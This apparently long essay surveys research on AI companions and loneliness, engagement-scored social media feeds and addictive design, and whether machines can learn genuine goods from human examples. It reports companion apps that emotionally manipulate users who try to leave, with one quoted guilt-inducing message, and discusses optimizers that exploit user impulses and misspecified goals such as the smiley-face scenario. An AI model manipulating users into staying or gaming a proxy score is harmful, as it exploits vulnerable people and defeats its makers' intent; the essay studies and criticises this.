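Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half, the control group, carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that participants found the conversations pleasant. Yet compared with the control group, they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and slightly more depressed.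 They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

This is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier, because participants were randomly assigned to have them. Li may have found no such harm because a trial with 296 students can easily miss a small one. But researchers asked the people in the French study to confide in a machine, and many might never have done so otherwise. Fréget suggests that the conversations sometimes prolonged people's brooding and left them less inclined to go out or call somebody. People who seek out an AI companion because they have nobody to call may respond differently.

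Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference was still there two weeks after participants resumed using AI. During the break, participants also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

Most of these participants weren't giving up a companion, because 84% used AI mainly for productivity. Without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to ChatGPT. Friendships can start this way, for example when someone asks a colleague to explain a spreadsheet. So a chatbot may reduce people's contact with each other even if it doesn't imitate a friend.

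### A year on Character.AI

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found evidence only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", but warned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain it.

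The most detailed study of companion users over time is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys covered how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. The study measured well-being as the average of six ratings, including life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging. The second survey also asked how much time people had spent with others in person over the past week.

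Heavy users mostly remained heavy users, and those who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later. At the second survey, heavier use went with less time in company. The standardised coefficient was −0.17, which means that someone whose use was one standard deviation above average tended to be 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people. More time with people went with higher well-being, with a coefficient of about 0.14. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the link between chatbots and well-being that runs through time with people:

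−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Companionship use and confiding in the chatbot each had an indirect effect of −0.02, which is too small for anyone to notice in one person's life.

After Zhang and colleagues accounted for time with people, no direct link between chatbot use and well-being was statistically significant. They conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains why heavier users were worse off. That seems too strong, because a real link can fail to reach significance in a sample of 439 people. The direct coefficient for intensity was −0.06, larger than the indirect one, and it only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

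Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey. Most of the 743 who were missing could not be contacted because they had left Prolific, the website Zhang and colleagues used to recruit them. At the first survey, those who later returned had tended to use the chatbots less intensively and to have lower well-being than those who did not. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the gap may be partly because happier people were more likely to drop out.

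Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each person was to return, based on factors such as age, well-being and chatbot use, and adjusting their models accordingly. This doesn't account for reasons for leaving that they didn't measure. For example, some users might have left because they had made friends and lost interest in both Character.AI and online surveys.

Even with no dropouts, the study would not prove that companions reduce time with people. Zhang and colleagues measured that time only once, in the same survey as chatbot use, so they can't tell whether it fell after people started using chatbots. A man who moves to a new city may see fewer people, feel worse and spend his evenings on Character.AI, all because of the move.

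To check whether timing mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced people's chatbot use at the second survey with simulated values for earlier in the year. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the simulated dates moved closer to the first survey. The French trial is better evidence that chatbots replace some time with other people, because in-person contact fell in the group randomly assigned to chatbots.

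### People with nobody to displace

None of these studies is about someone like the lonely man. Most of Li's students weren't severely lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on that trial and on the year-long study with Folk, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. A chatbot can't reduce the time the man spends with friends if he has none, but it might make him less likely to look for any.

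The evidence on isolated people is encouraging but thin. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this was due to the chatbot. The results of Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey are less encouraging. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and those who did so had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so these users may have felt worse before they started.

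Averages may also hide large differences between users. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. They concluded that a companion intensifies its user's existing emotional state, which helps some people and harms others. Thirty interviews can't establish how common each outcome is, but they are a reason not to expect one answer for everybody.

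### When a company changes the companion

Do and colleagues list Replika's removal of erotic role-play among 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, users lost a companion or the model behind it altogether. The company behind Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, shut down when its funding collapsed. Other changes were smaller, such as the Chai app limiting visible chat history to the last 14 days.

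For 19 of these events, Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums about the companions, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to classify each post for signs of distress, such as anxiety or suicidal thoughts. To allow for events that affected everybody, they compared these forums with others about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

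On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when a change took effect, and the odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%. If 2 posts in 100 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2 would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal expression is less certain, because its 95% interval includes the possibility of no change. The immediate response was worse when a change removed something users relied on to keep the relationship going. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations or keep using the old model for a while.

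These figures describe forums, not individual people. Someone who rarely posts may post often in the week her companion disappears, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody else felt worse. Except for complete losses of access, Do and colleagues left out most changes that users had not complained about, so their sample probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update.

But the distress itself is hard to doubt. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, and less only than losing a pet. They felt closer to it than to a close friend, but not closer than to a close family member. ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to anyone they knew.

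Like the soldiers' grief for Boomer, this shows that people were attached to something, but it doesn't show that the attachment was mutual. Users may even supply much of the relationship themselves. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions chat once a week with a generic chatbot. By the third week, the way they saw it had become much more like the way they saw their own companions.

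### Too much attachment?

De Freitas thinks AI companions provoke unusually strong attachment. Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers, and later extended it to adults. Someone who is attached to another person wants to stay close to them, suffers when they are gone, turns to them for comfort and draws confidence from them to explore the world. De Freitas finds all four signs in users of AI companions, though he says the evidence that users gain this confidence is tentative.

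He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that rarely occur together. A celebrity doesn't reply and a friend is sometimes asleep or critical, but a companion always answers and usually approves. This explains why people might become attached quickly. His evidence is less clear on whether the attachment is stronger than normal, since Replika users felt closer to family than to their companion and expected to mourn a pet more. These users also chose to keep using Replika, so we can't tell from them how attached a typical person would become.

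De Freitas's more original claim is that users may want to care for the companion, because people want to help someone who seems distressed and a companion can appear to be. He cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One message read "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages kept people in the conversation longer. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone who needs her.

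If Li is right that students stayed lonely because they couldn't give Sam anything back, a developer could try to improve Sam by making it need help. Users might then feel that they mattered, but they would be giving their care to something that couldn't benefit from it, and would have less left for other people. De Freitas predicts that feeling responsible for a companion will help explain why some users withdraw from human company, but nobody seems to have tested this.

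### What can a well-being scale test?

If a better version of Sam reduced loneliness by 9% in two weeks, as the fellow students did, its makers could fairly advertise it as a treatment for mild loneliness. But if it has no mind, it still wouldn't be a friend on most philosophers' accounts. The deceived businessman would probably also have scored low on a loneliness scale, even though he lacked real friendship.

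Real friendship can also lower a person's score. A woman who spends a year nursing a dying friend may sleep badly, see few other people and report low life satisfaction, but that wouldn't make the friendship fake. In the French trial, talking to chatbots made people lonelier on average. Some human friends also make people lonelier, so this result doesn't show that chatbots can't be friends.

Well-being scales can therefore test whether companions have the effects that make friendship useful. So far, companions seem to provide immediate comfort but not lasting relief, at least for people who have others to talk to. This matters even to someone who is sure that no chatbot is a friend, because people might otherwise spend some of that time with friends or people who could become friends.

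Some of the comfort may also depend on what users believe about the companion. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, told some participants that a Replika character had a deep mind and emotions, and told others that it only simulated them. After talking to it for 15 minutes, the first group were somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in tune with such a companion. A company could therefore make the same companion seem better to users by describing it differently.

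Other findings are more relevant to whether the relationship is friendship. A message that makes a user feel guilty for going to bed is poor evidence of goodwill towards him. The students lacked empathy for Sam, which suggests that they didn't care much about it either. That is reasonable if there was nobody to care about.

Li's trial also offers some guidance on choosing a proxy for friendship. If she had counted expressions of empathy, Sam would have beaten the students, and if she had measured mood just after texting, they would have come out about even. The students did better on loneliness after two weeks and on the number of pairs who exchanged contact details. These two measures look like better proxies, but nobody had designed Sam to score well on them. A chatbot optimized for exchanging contact details would soon ask users for their phone numbers, whether or not it gave them what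 friendship gives.

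## What did social media and games built to hold attention do to friendship and play?

Facebook spent years ranking posts by how much contact they produced between people, which makes it a real counterpart to the hypothetical chatbot that collects phone numbers. In 2018 it introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions", and leaked documents later revealed much of what followed. Although the company made its money from advertising and wasn't working from a philosopher's list of goods, it did try to write something like friendship into an objective.

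### How a feed predicts what people will do

Most users have far more posts waiting than they could read, so software sets the order in which they appear. Engineers train it on records of what people did with earlier posts. Each record also includes facts about the post and the user, such as who wrote the post and how often the user has commented on that person's posts. The software can then estimate how likely a particular user is to like, share or comment on a new post.

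Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how Facebook now orders posts in a user's feed. The system gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and pages, and a simple model narrows them down to about 500. Other models predict, for example, whether the user will scroll past a post or open the list of people who liked it. The system then scores each post and puts the highest-scoring ones first.

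The number of points given to each reaction strongly affects which posts you see first. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 30. You have a 40% chance of liking your sister's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. You have a 2% chance of liking a stranger's insulting post and a 5% chance of writing an angry reply, so it scores 0.02 + 1.5 = 1.52 and appears above the photo.

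The models that rank Meta's feed learn from records that contain only what people did, so they learn to predict behaviour, though Meta describes the posts at the top as the ones its system predicts users will find most valuable. A company that tests several versions of a feed and keeps the most used one also selects for behaviour.

### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that feeds would still disappoint people if platforms cared only about their users' happiness and not about profit. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

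In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and what she really wants is what the considered self wants. She looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive self and she moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise her considered self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v to her until she has had enough, and takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. The expected length of her visit and her expected benefit from it are

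Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she looked at after she'd had enough. The table uses made-up values of v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that an item appeals to impulse (p) | Items she wanted | Extra items | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
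| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If a platform kept raising p, her visits would grow to three times their original length, at which point she would get nothing from them. If p rose any further, she would expect to lose by visiting and would stop without warning.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for platforms that can change only how moreish their content is, and also for a case where more moreish items are somewhat more valuable. If a platform instead improves its content, raising v and q, visits get longer and the user benefits. No one can tell from the length of a visit which change the platform made. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder a user's feed for her own good would have the same difficulty with only the same data.

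One could object that the considered self isn't always right. A man who plans every hour might be better off for an evening he wasted watching silly videos with his brother. The model also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit. If they underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

### Points for meaningful interaction

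In January 2018, the head of Facebook's News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the site would favour posts that start conversations, such as a friend asking for advice or for trip recommendations. Posts that goaded people into commenting didn't count as meaningful interaction, and Facebook would continue to push them down the feed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

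The company also had another motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, found that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. According to Metz, a reporter for CNN Business, the company came up with its plan quickly that December. It gave points for each kind of interaction:

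| What a user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Liked a post | 1 |
| Reacted with an emoji, reshared without adding text, or replied to an invitation | 5 |
| Wrote a significant comment or message, or made a significant reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by an amount that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Among friends, these points make some sense. Writing to a friend takes more effort than tapping a button, and someone who gets ten thoughtful replies to a request for advice has probably benefited. But people also write long comments to strangers they despise. A list of things that white people say, published by BuzzFeed, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments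 would have been worth 480,000 likes before any multiplier. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook's software only ranked the posts, and people who wanted an audience worked out which kinds it ranked highly and wrote more of them.

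The change succeeded by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

### Repairing the score

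Facebook's staff proposed several repairs, including removing a boost for posts that its software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for those subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it. In her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The score for meaningful social interactions (MSI) had begun as a proxy for closer relationships, but it was now a reason to reject improvements.

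*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of information between a user and the stock market. The user's wish for connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report, describes several more mistakes in the scoring. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click the angry emoji on things they disliked, although each click counted as five likes and made Facebook show similar posts more often. Comments consisting of "yes" or a full stop counted as 15 likes, so Mosseri's rule against goading people into commenting was easy to get round. Facebook could also halve the score of a post it considered harmful. This worked on an average post, with a score of a few hundred,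 but some posts scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top after the cut.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. In September 2020 the company reduced the value of an angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Facebook could apparently have made this change years earlier without losing anything by its own measures.

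A commentator at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that Facebook had given "love" the same weight as "angry", and that people clicked "love" 25 to 30 times as often. This fairly corrects the idea that the company set out to reward anger, but it doesn't show that the weight was harmless, because a post that makes people furious also collects comments and reshares.

Facebook disputed the Journal's reporting in general. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Clegg, then a vice president of the company, accused the paper of quoting selectively and inventing bad motives. He said that Facebook could reasonably reject a researcher's idea if its drawbacks were too great. A spokesman told the Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Both arguments are reasonable, though Clegg did not discuss the points system. The documents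 are good evidence that the score rose for things users didn't value. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm this did, since publishers and political parties had their own reasons to complain, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on friendships.

Facebook tried at least two measures closer to friendship. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes how Facebook asked users to name their closest friends, then looked for patterns, such as being in the same photos, to predict whose posts people wanted. Merrill and Oremus also describe experiments in which Facebook showed people more posts from some of their friends, chosen at random, and later checked whether the pairs were still in touch. Asking people who their friends are is much better than counting comments, but it doesn't show whether another hour on Facebook is good for the friendship.

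Friends' posts have since become a small part of both of Meta's main apps. In a 2025 antitrust ruling reported by SpaceDaily, Judge James Boasberg found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Most of the rest goes to short videos that software recommends. Boasberg found it "impossible to believe" that users would prefer the versions of ten years ago (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). He also observed that people now tend to share what they find by private message, so friends may talk as much as ever, but less in the feed.

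### Leaving alone

If these platforms made people much unhappier, their users should feel much better after leaving. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, tested this with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to leave the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest, the control group, $25 to leave for the first week only. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

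Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of 100 people ranked by emotional state up about two places. The average psychological intervention produces an improvement of 0.27. Leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.041, which could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Exploratory analysis suggested larger effects for Facebook users over 35 and female Instagram users under 25.

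We can't learn much about friendship from these results. Participants could still talk to their friends on Messenger and WhatsApp. They spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps. Most of their friends also stayed on the platform they left.

### Leaving together

Leaving social media might be very different if everybody left at once. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with real money and more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would want for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how much the student would want if the other participants on campus had also been asked to leave. Finally, they asked how much it would be worth to the student to have all the participants,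 including the student, leave together.

| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| To leave after others had been asked to | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| To have everyone leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone on their campus to leave the platform together. The average TikTok user would have paid $24 for this, but leaving alone would have made her $55 worse off, so she stayed. Users who would have paid for everyone to leave most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying. When the average included students who didn't use TikTok, the amount they would have paid to remove it from campus rose to $43.

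Bursztyn and colleagues asked similar questions about map apps to check whether the students simply disliked phones or technology companies. People wanted to keep the map apps even if everyone else lost them too. The results may not apply to other users, since only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. But they cast serious doubt on the inference from heavy use that a social product is good for its users, because a company can increase use by making life worse for people without the product.

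### More than they meant to

Some people also use social media more than they want to. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of six kinds of app, including Facebook, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended it was still 12 minutes lower than in the control group. This suggests that using the apps less made it easier to keep using them less.

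Another group received a tool for setting daily limits on their own phones. Nobody had to use it, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which suggests they wanted to use the apps less than they did. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no problems with self-control. The excess varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 for 13%.

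These excess minutes resemble the extra items in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. But the original paper on the experiment, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. Real users may therefore keep returning after the model's user would have left.

Overuse does not make social media bad overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that it causes a loss of about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Bursztyn and colleagues' findings give reason to distrust the larger figures, since such estimates usually assume that everyone else keeps using the platform. Some of that value may be relief at not being left out.

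A few users may suffer badly even if the average harm is small. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge upheld the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies have since appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

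### One more go

Before social media existed, casinos were already measuring how long they could keep people at a machine, which the industry called "time on device". The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among slot-machine players and designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Slot-machine play is fast and has no natural stopping point. On machines with many betting lines, someone who bets a dollar and gets thirty cents back may still see the lights and hear the sounds of a win. Some heavy players told Schüll that they now played to stay in the "machine zone" rather than to win. In that state, they stopped noticing time, money and other people.

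By Suits's definition they were hardly playing a game, since they weren't trying to achieve anything that the rules made difficult. The pensioner at bingo isn't playing one either, yet her evening seemed fine. The difference may be in how each would judge the time the next morning. The DSM-5, psychiatrists' standard diagnostic manual, recognises gambling disorder, which involves carrying on despite harm and having trouble stopping, but it doesn't recognise addiction to social media.

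Mobile games use some of the same features. In Candy Crush, a puzzle game, a player who keeps failing runs out of lives and has to wait, pay or ask friends for more. In *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth*, Larche, Musielak and Dixon (2017) found that players were more frustrated after narrowly failing a level than after an ordinary loss, but had a stronger urge to continue. A designer who looked only at whether people played again would count those narrow failures as a success.

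Many games also sell loot boxes, packages of virtual items whose contents the buyer can't see in advance. Zendle and Cairns surveyed 7,422 gamers in 2018 and found that those who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more severe gambling problems. Loot boxes might cause these problems or attract people who already have them, and a single survey can't distinguish the two. Either way, a company that earns most from its biggest spenders may earn much of that money from people who can't easily stop.

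Ordinary video games look much less worrying. Vuorre and colleagues (2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games, using publishers' records of playing time, and found that playing time had little or no effect on well-being. The study lasted only six weeks and did not cover gambling machines. But its result fits what most players would say, that they like games and often play them with friends.

### A better target

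A charity that wanted to promote friendship would have less reason than Facebook to protect a bad score. It would still have to learn from records of what people do, but it could also ask users the next day about their evening, or treat the time limits they set for themselves as evidence of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a small amount of such information could help a platform distinguish what users value from what they find hard to resist. In 2018, Facebook's own surveys showed early signs of a problem that its score did not reveal.

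But a stronger optimizer would be harder to correct in time. Facebook could only choose among posts that people had written, and publishers needed months to learn what it rewarded. A system that writes its own posts could try thousands of versions in a day and find the one each user finds hardest to resist. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, p would no longer be limited by what human authors can think of.

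The freedom to leave protects users less than it seems to. In that model, a user leaves once she expects staying to make her worse off, but this assumes that her life without the platform stays as good as before. An optimizer that scored points for each real friendship begun or continued through its app could persuade the organisers of every football match and quiz night in town to send their invitations only through the app. The friendships would be real and the optimizer would score very well, but anyone who deleted the app would soon stop hearing from their friends.

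## Can a machine learn from human examples which goods are genuine?

Facebook's staff chose by hand how many points a comment was worth. A scorer could instead show a machine thousands of relationships, each labelled genuine or hollow, and let it learn the difference. She wouldn't need to define "genuine", since the machine might pick up a pattern that nobody can write down.

### Learning to recognise a smile

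In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as their most basic values, so that human happiness would be the machines' reward.

Yudkowsky objected that the result might be his galaxy of microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures of faces would certainly not fool it.

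In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that classifying the examples correctly doesn't show that a machine has learned the category its teachers intended. Suppose the teachers label three pictures as smiles, and label some frowns, some cats, a boat and a car as other things. The machine later encounters a molecular smiley face. The labelled examples fit both a rule that counts it as a smile and a rule that excludes it.

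Even with more examples, many concepts would still fit them all, and the machine would have to choose among them. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, so the number of concepts is 2 raised to the power of the number of images. Each labelled example eliminates half of the remaining concepts, so no realistic number of examples could leave only one. The machine's choice among the rest depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

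Yudkowsky tells a story, which he admits may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly sorted 100 photos it had never seen, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Yudkowsky thinks smiles are harder than tanks for a machine to learn to classify, because what counts as a smile depends on the classifier's purpose. Hibbard would exclude a molecular smiley face because he doesn't want a galaxy full of them. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Photographs of smiling people don't show which of these purposes the labellers had.

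Friendship has the same problem. A machine trained on examples of friendship from 1990, before companion chatbots, could have learned that friends are people who care about each other or that they are people who remember each other's birthdays, and few of its examples would have distinguished between the two.

Yudkowsky also thought a perfect recogniser would not be enough. A machine that recognised exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. In 2004 Hibbard added that expressions of human agreement should help define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

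### What language models changed

If you ask a current language model whether a galaxy of molecular smiley faces would be a good way to make people happy, you get the answer no, and nobody had to define a smile for it first.

Critics of the essay take this as evidence that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about inductive bias. Counting all possible concepts is a poor guide to what a neural network will learn if such networks are strongly biased towards the sensible ones. He had also made fun of the idea of building a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games, and neural networks now play chess very well.

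His defenders reply that he never doubted that a superintelligence could work out what people mean. A machine that cared only about pleasing its questioners would also give the right answer about smiley faces. That is a fair point about motives, but the essay was also about whether examples can convey where a boundary lies, and language models have done much better at learning such boundaries than the essay would lead readers to expect.

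However, the smiley face is now a weak test. People were arguing about it online before anyone built these models, so the answer is probably in their training data.

A model trained to tell genuine goods from hollow ones has to classify ordinary cases correctly, not just one famous example. It should be able to tell a friend from a salesman, for instance. It should also handle cases unlike anything in its training, such as a companion that its makers have copied a thousand times. If an optimizer uses the model's ratings as a score, those ratings have to stay accurate even as the optimizer searches for whatever scores highest.

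### Ordinary cases

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. Language models then labelled the values that Claude's answers showed, such as honesty or thoroughness. The labels covered 3,307 different values, and human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with them 98.8% of the time.

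The values varied sensibly with the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often when people asked for advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. Autonomy meant different things for patients and students. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in 3% of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

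A label such as "healthy boundaries" doesn't show that the advice was good, and another copy of Claude assigned most of the labels. Still, a machine that learned only a crude proxy for good relationships would be unlikely to adjust its advice in this way.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis to explain why machines might learn human concepts readily. A room contains an enormous number of air molecules, but a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict how the air will affect anything outside the room. Wentworth suggests that most of the world can be summarized in this way. If so, the useful summaries are features of the world, human words mostly refer to them, and very different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. Learners would then ignore nearly all possible concepts, so the number of possible concepts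 would matter little.

This is plausible for temperature and trees, but less clear for categories that depend on what people want. An expert on plants could tell an oak from an ash without knowing anything about gardeners, but she couldn't tell which plants were weeds, because a weed is a plant growing where someone doesn't want it. Yudkowsky calls categories like this unnatural, and he counts "smile" as one when it serves as a machine's goal.

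But the expert could learn about weeds by studying gardeners, since what gardeners want is also part of the world. Language models are in a good position to do this. Their developers train them to predict human writing, much of which is about what people love, regret and complain about, and a model with no grasp of these things would predict it badly. This seems the best reason to think that a machine could learn to recognise friendship even if friendship is shapeless.

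A model trained on human examples learns how people talk about friendship, including their mistakes. The deceived businessman's neighbours, for example, would have described a devoted family. People also disagree about newer cases such as chatbots, which many Character.AI users call friends and most philosophers would not. A model that has read both groups can imitate either.

### Cases nobody has judged before

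Yudkowsky imagines showing a machine pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then asking it whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people who labelled the pictures never had to weigh the considerations that now seem important.

Machines are hard to test on cases like this because people don't know the answers either. Research proposals are a partial substitute. Each one is new, and judging it means judging which knowledge would be worth having. A scorer with "important knowledge" on her list has to make the same judgment.

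Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether language models agree with experienced researchers about proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs.

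The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have chosen it in 77%. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

Baig and colleagues report that the frontier models scored between about 41% and 60% on the 92 pairs. Someone tossing a coin would average 50% and would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so these results give little reason to think that any of the models can do the task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

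The test may have been unfair to both the researchers and the models. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

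The human labels also took much work. The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% after them, once Baig and colleagues had also removed the less confident judgements. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work. Quick labels from experts working alone would have given a machine very little to learn from.

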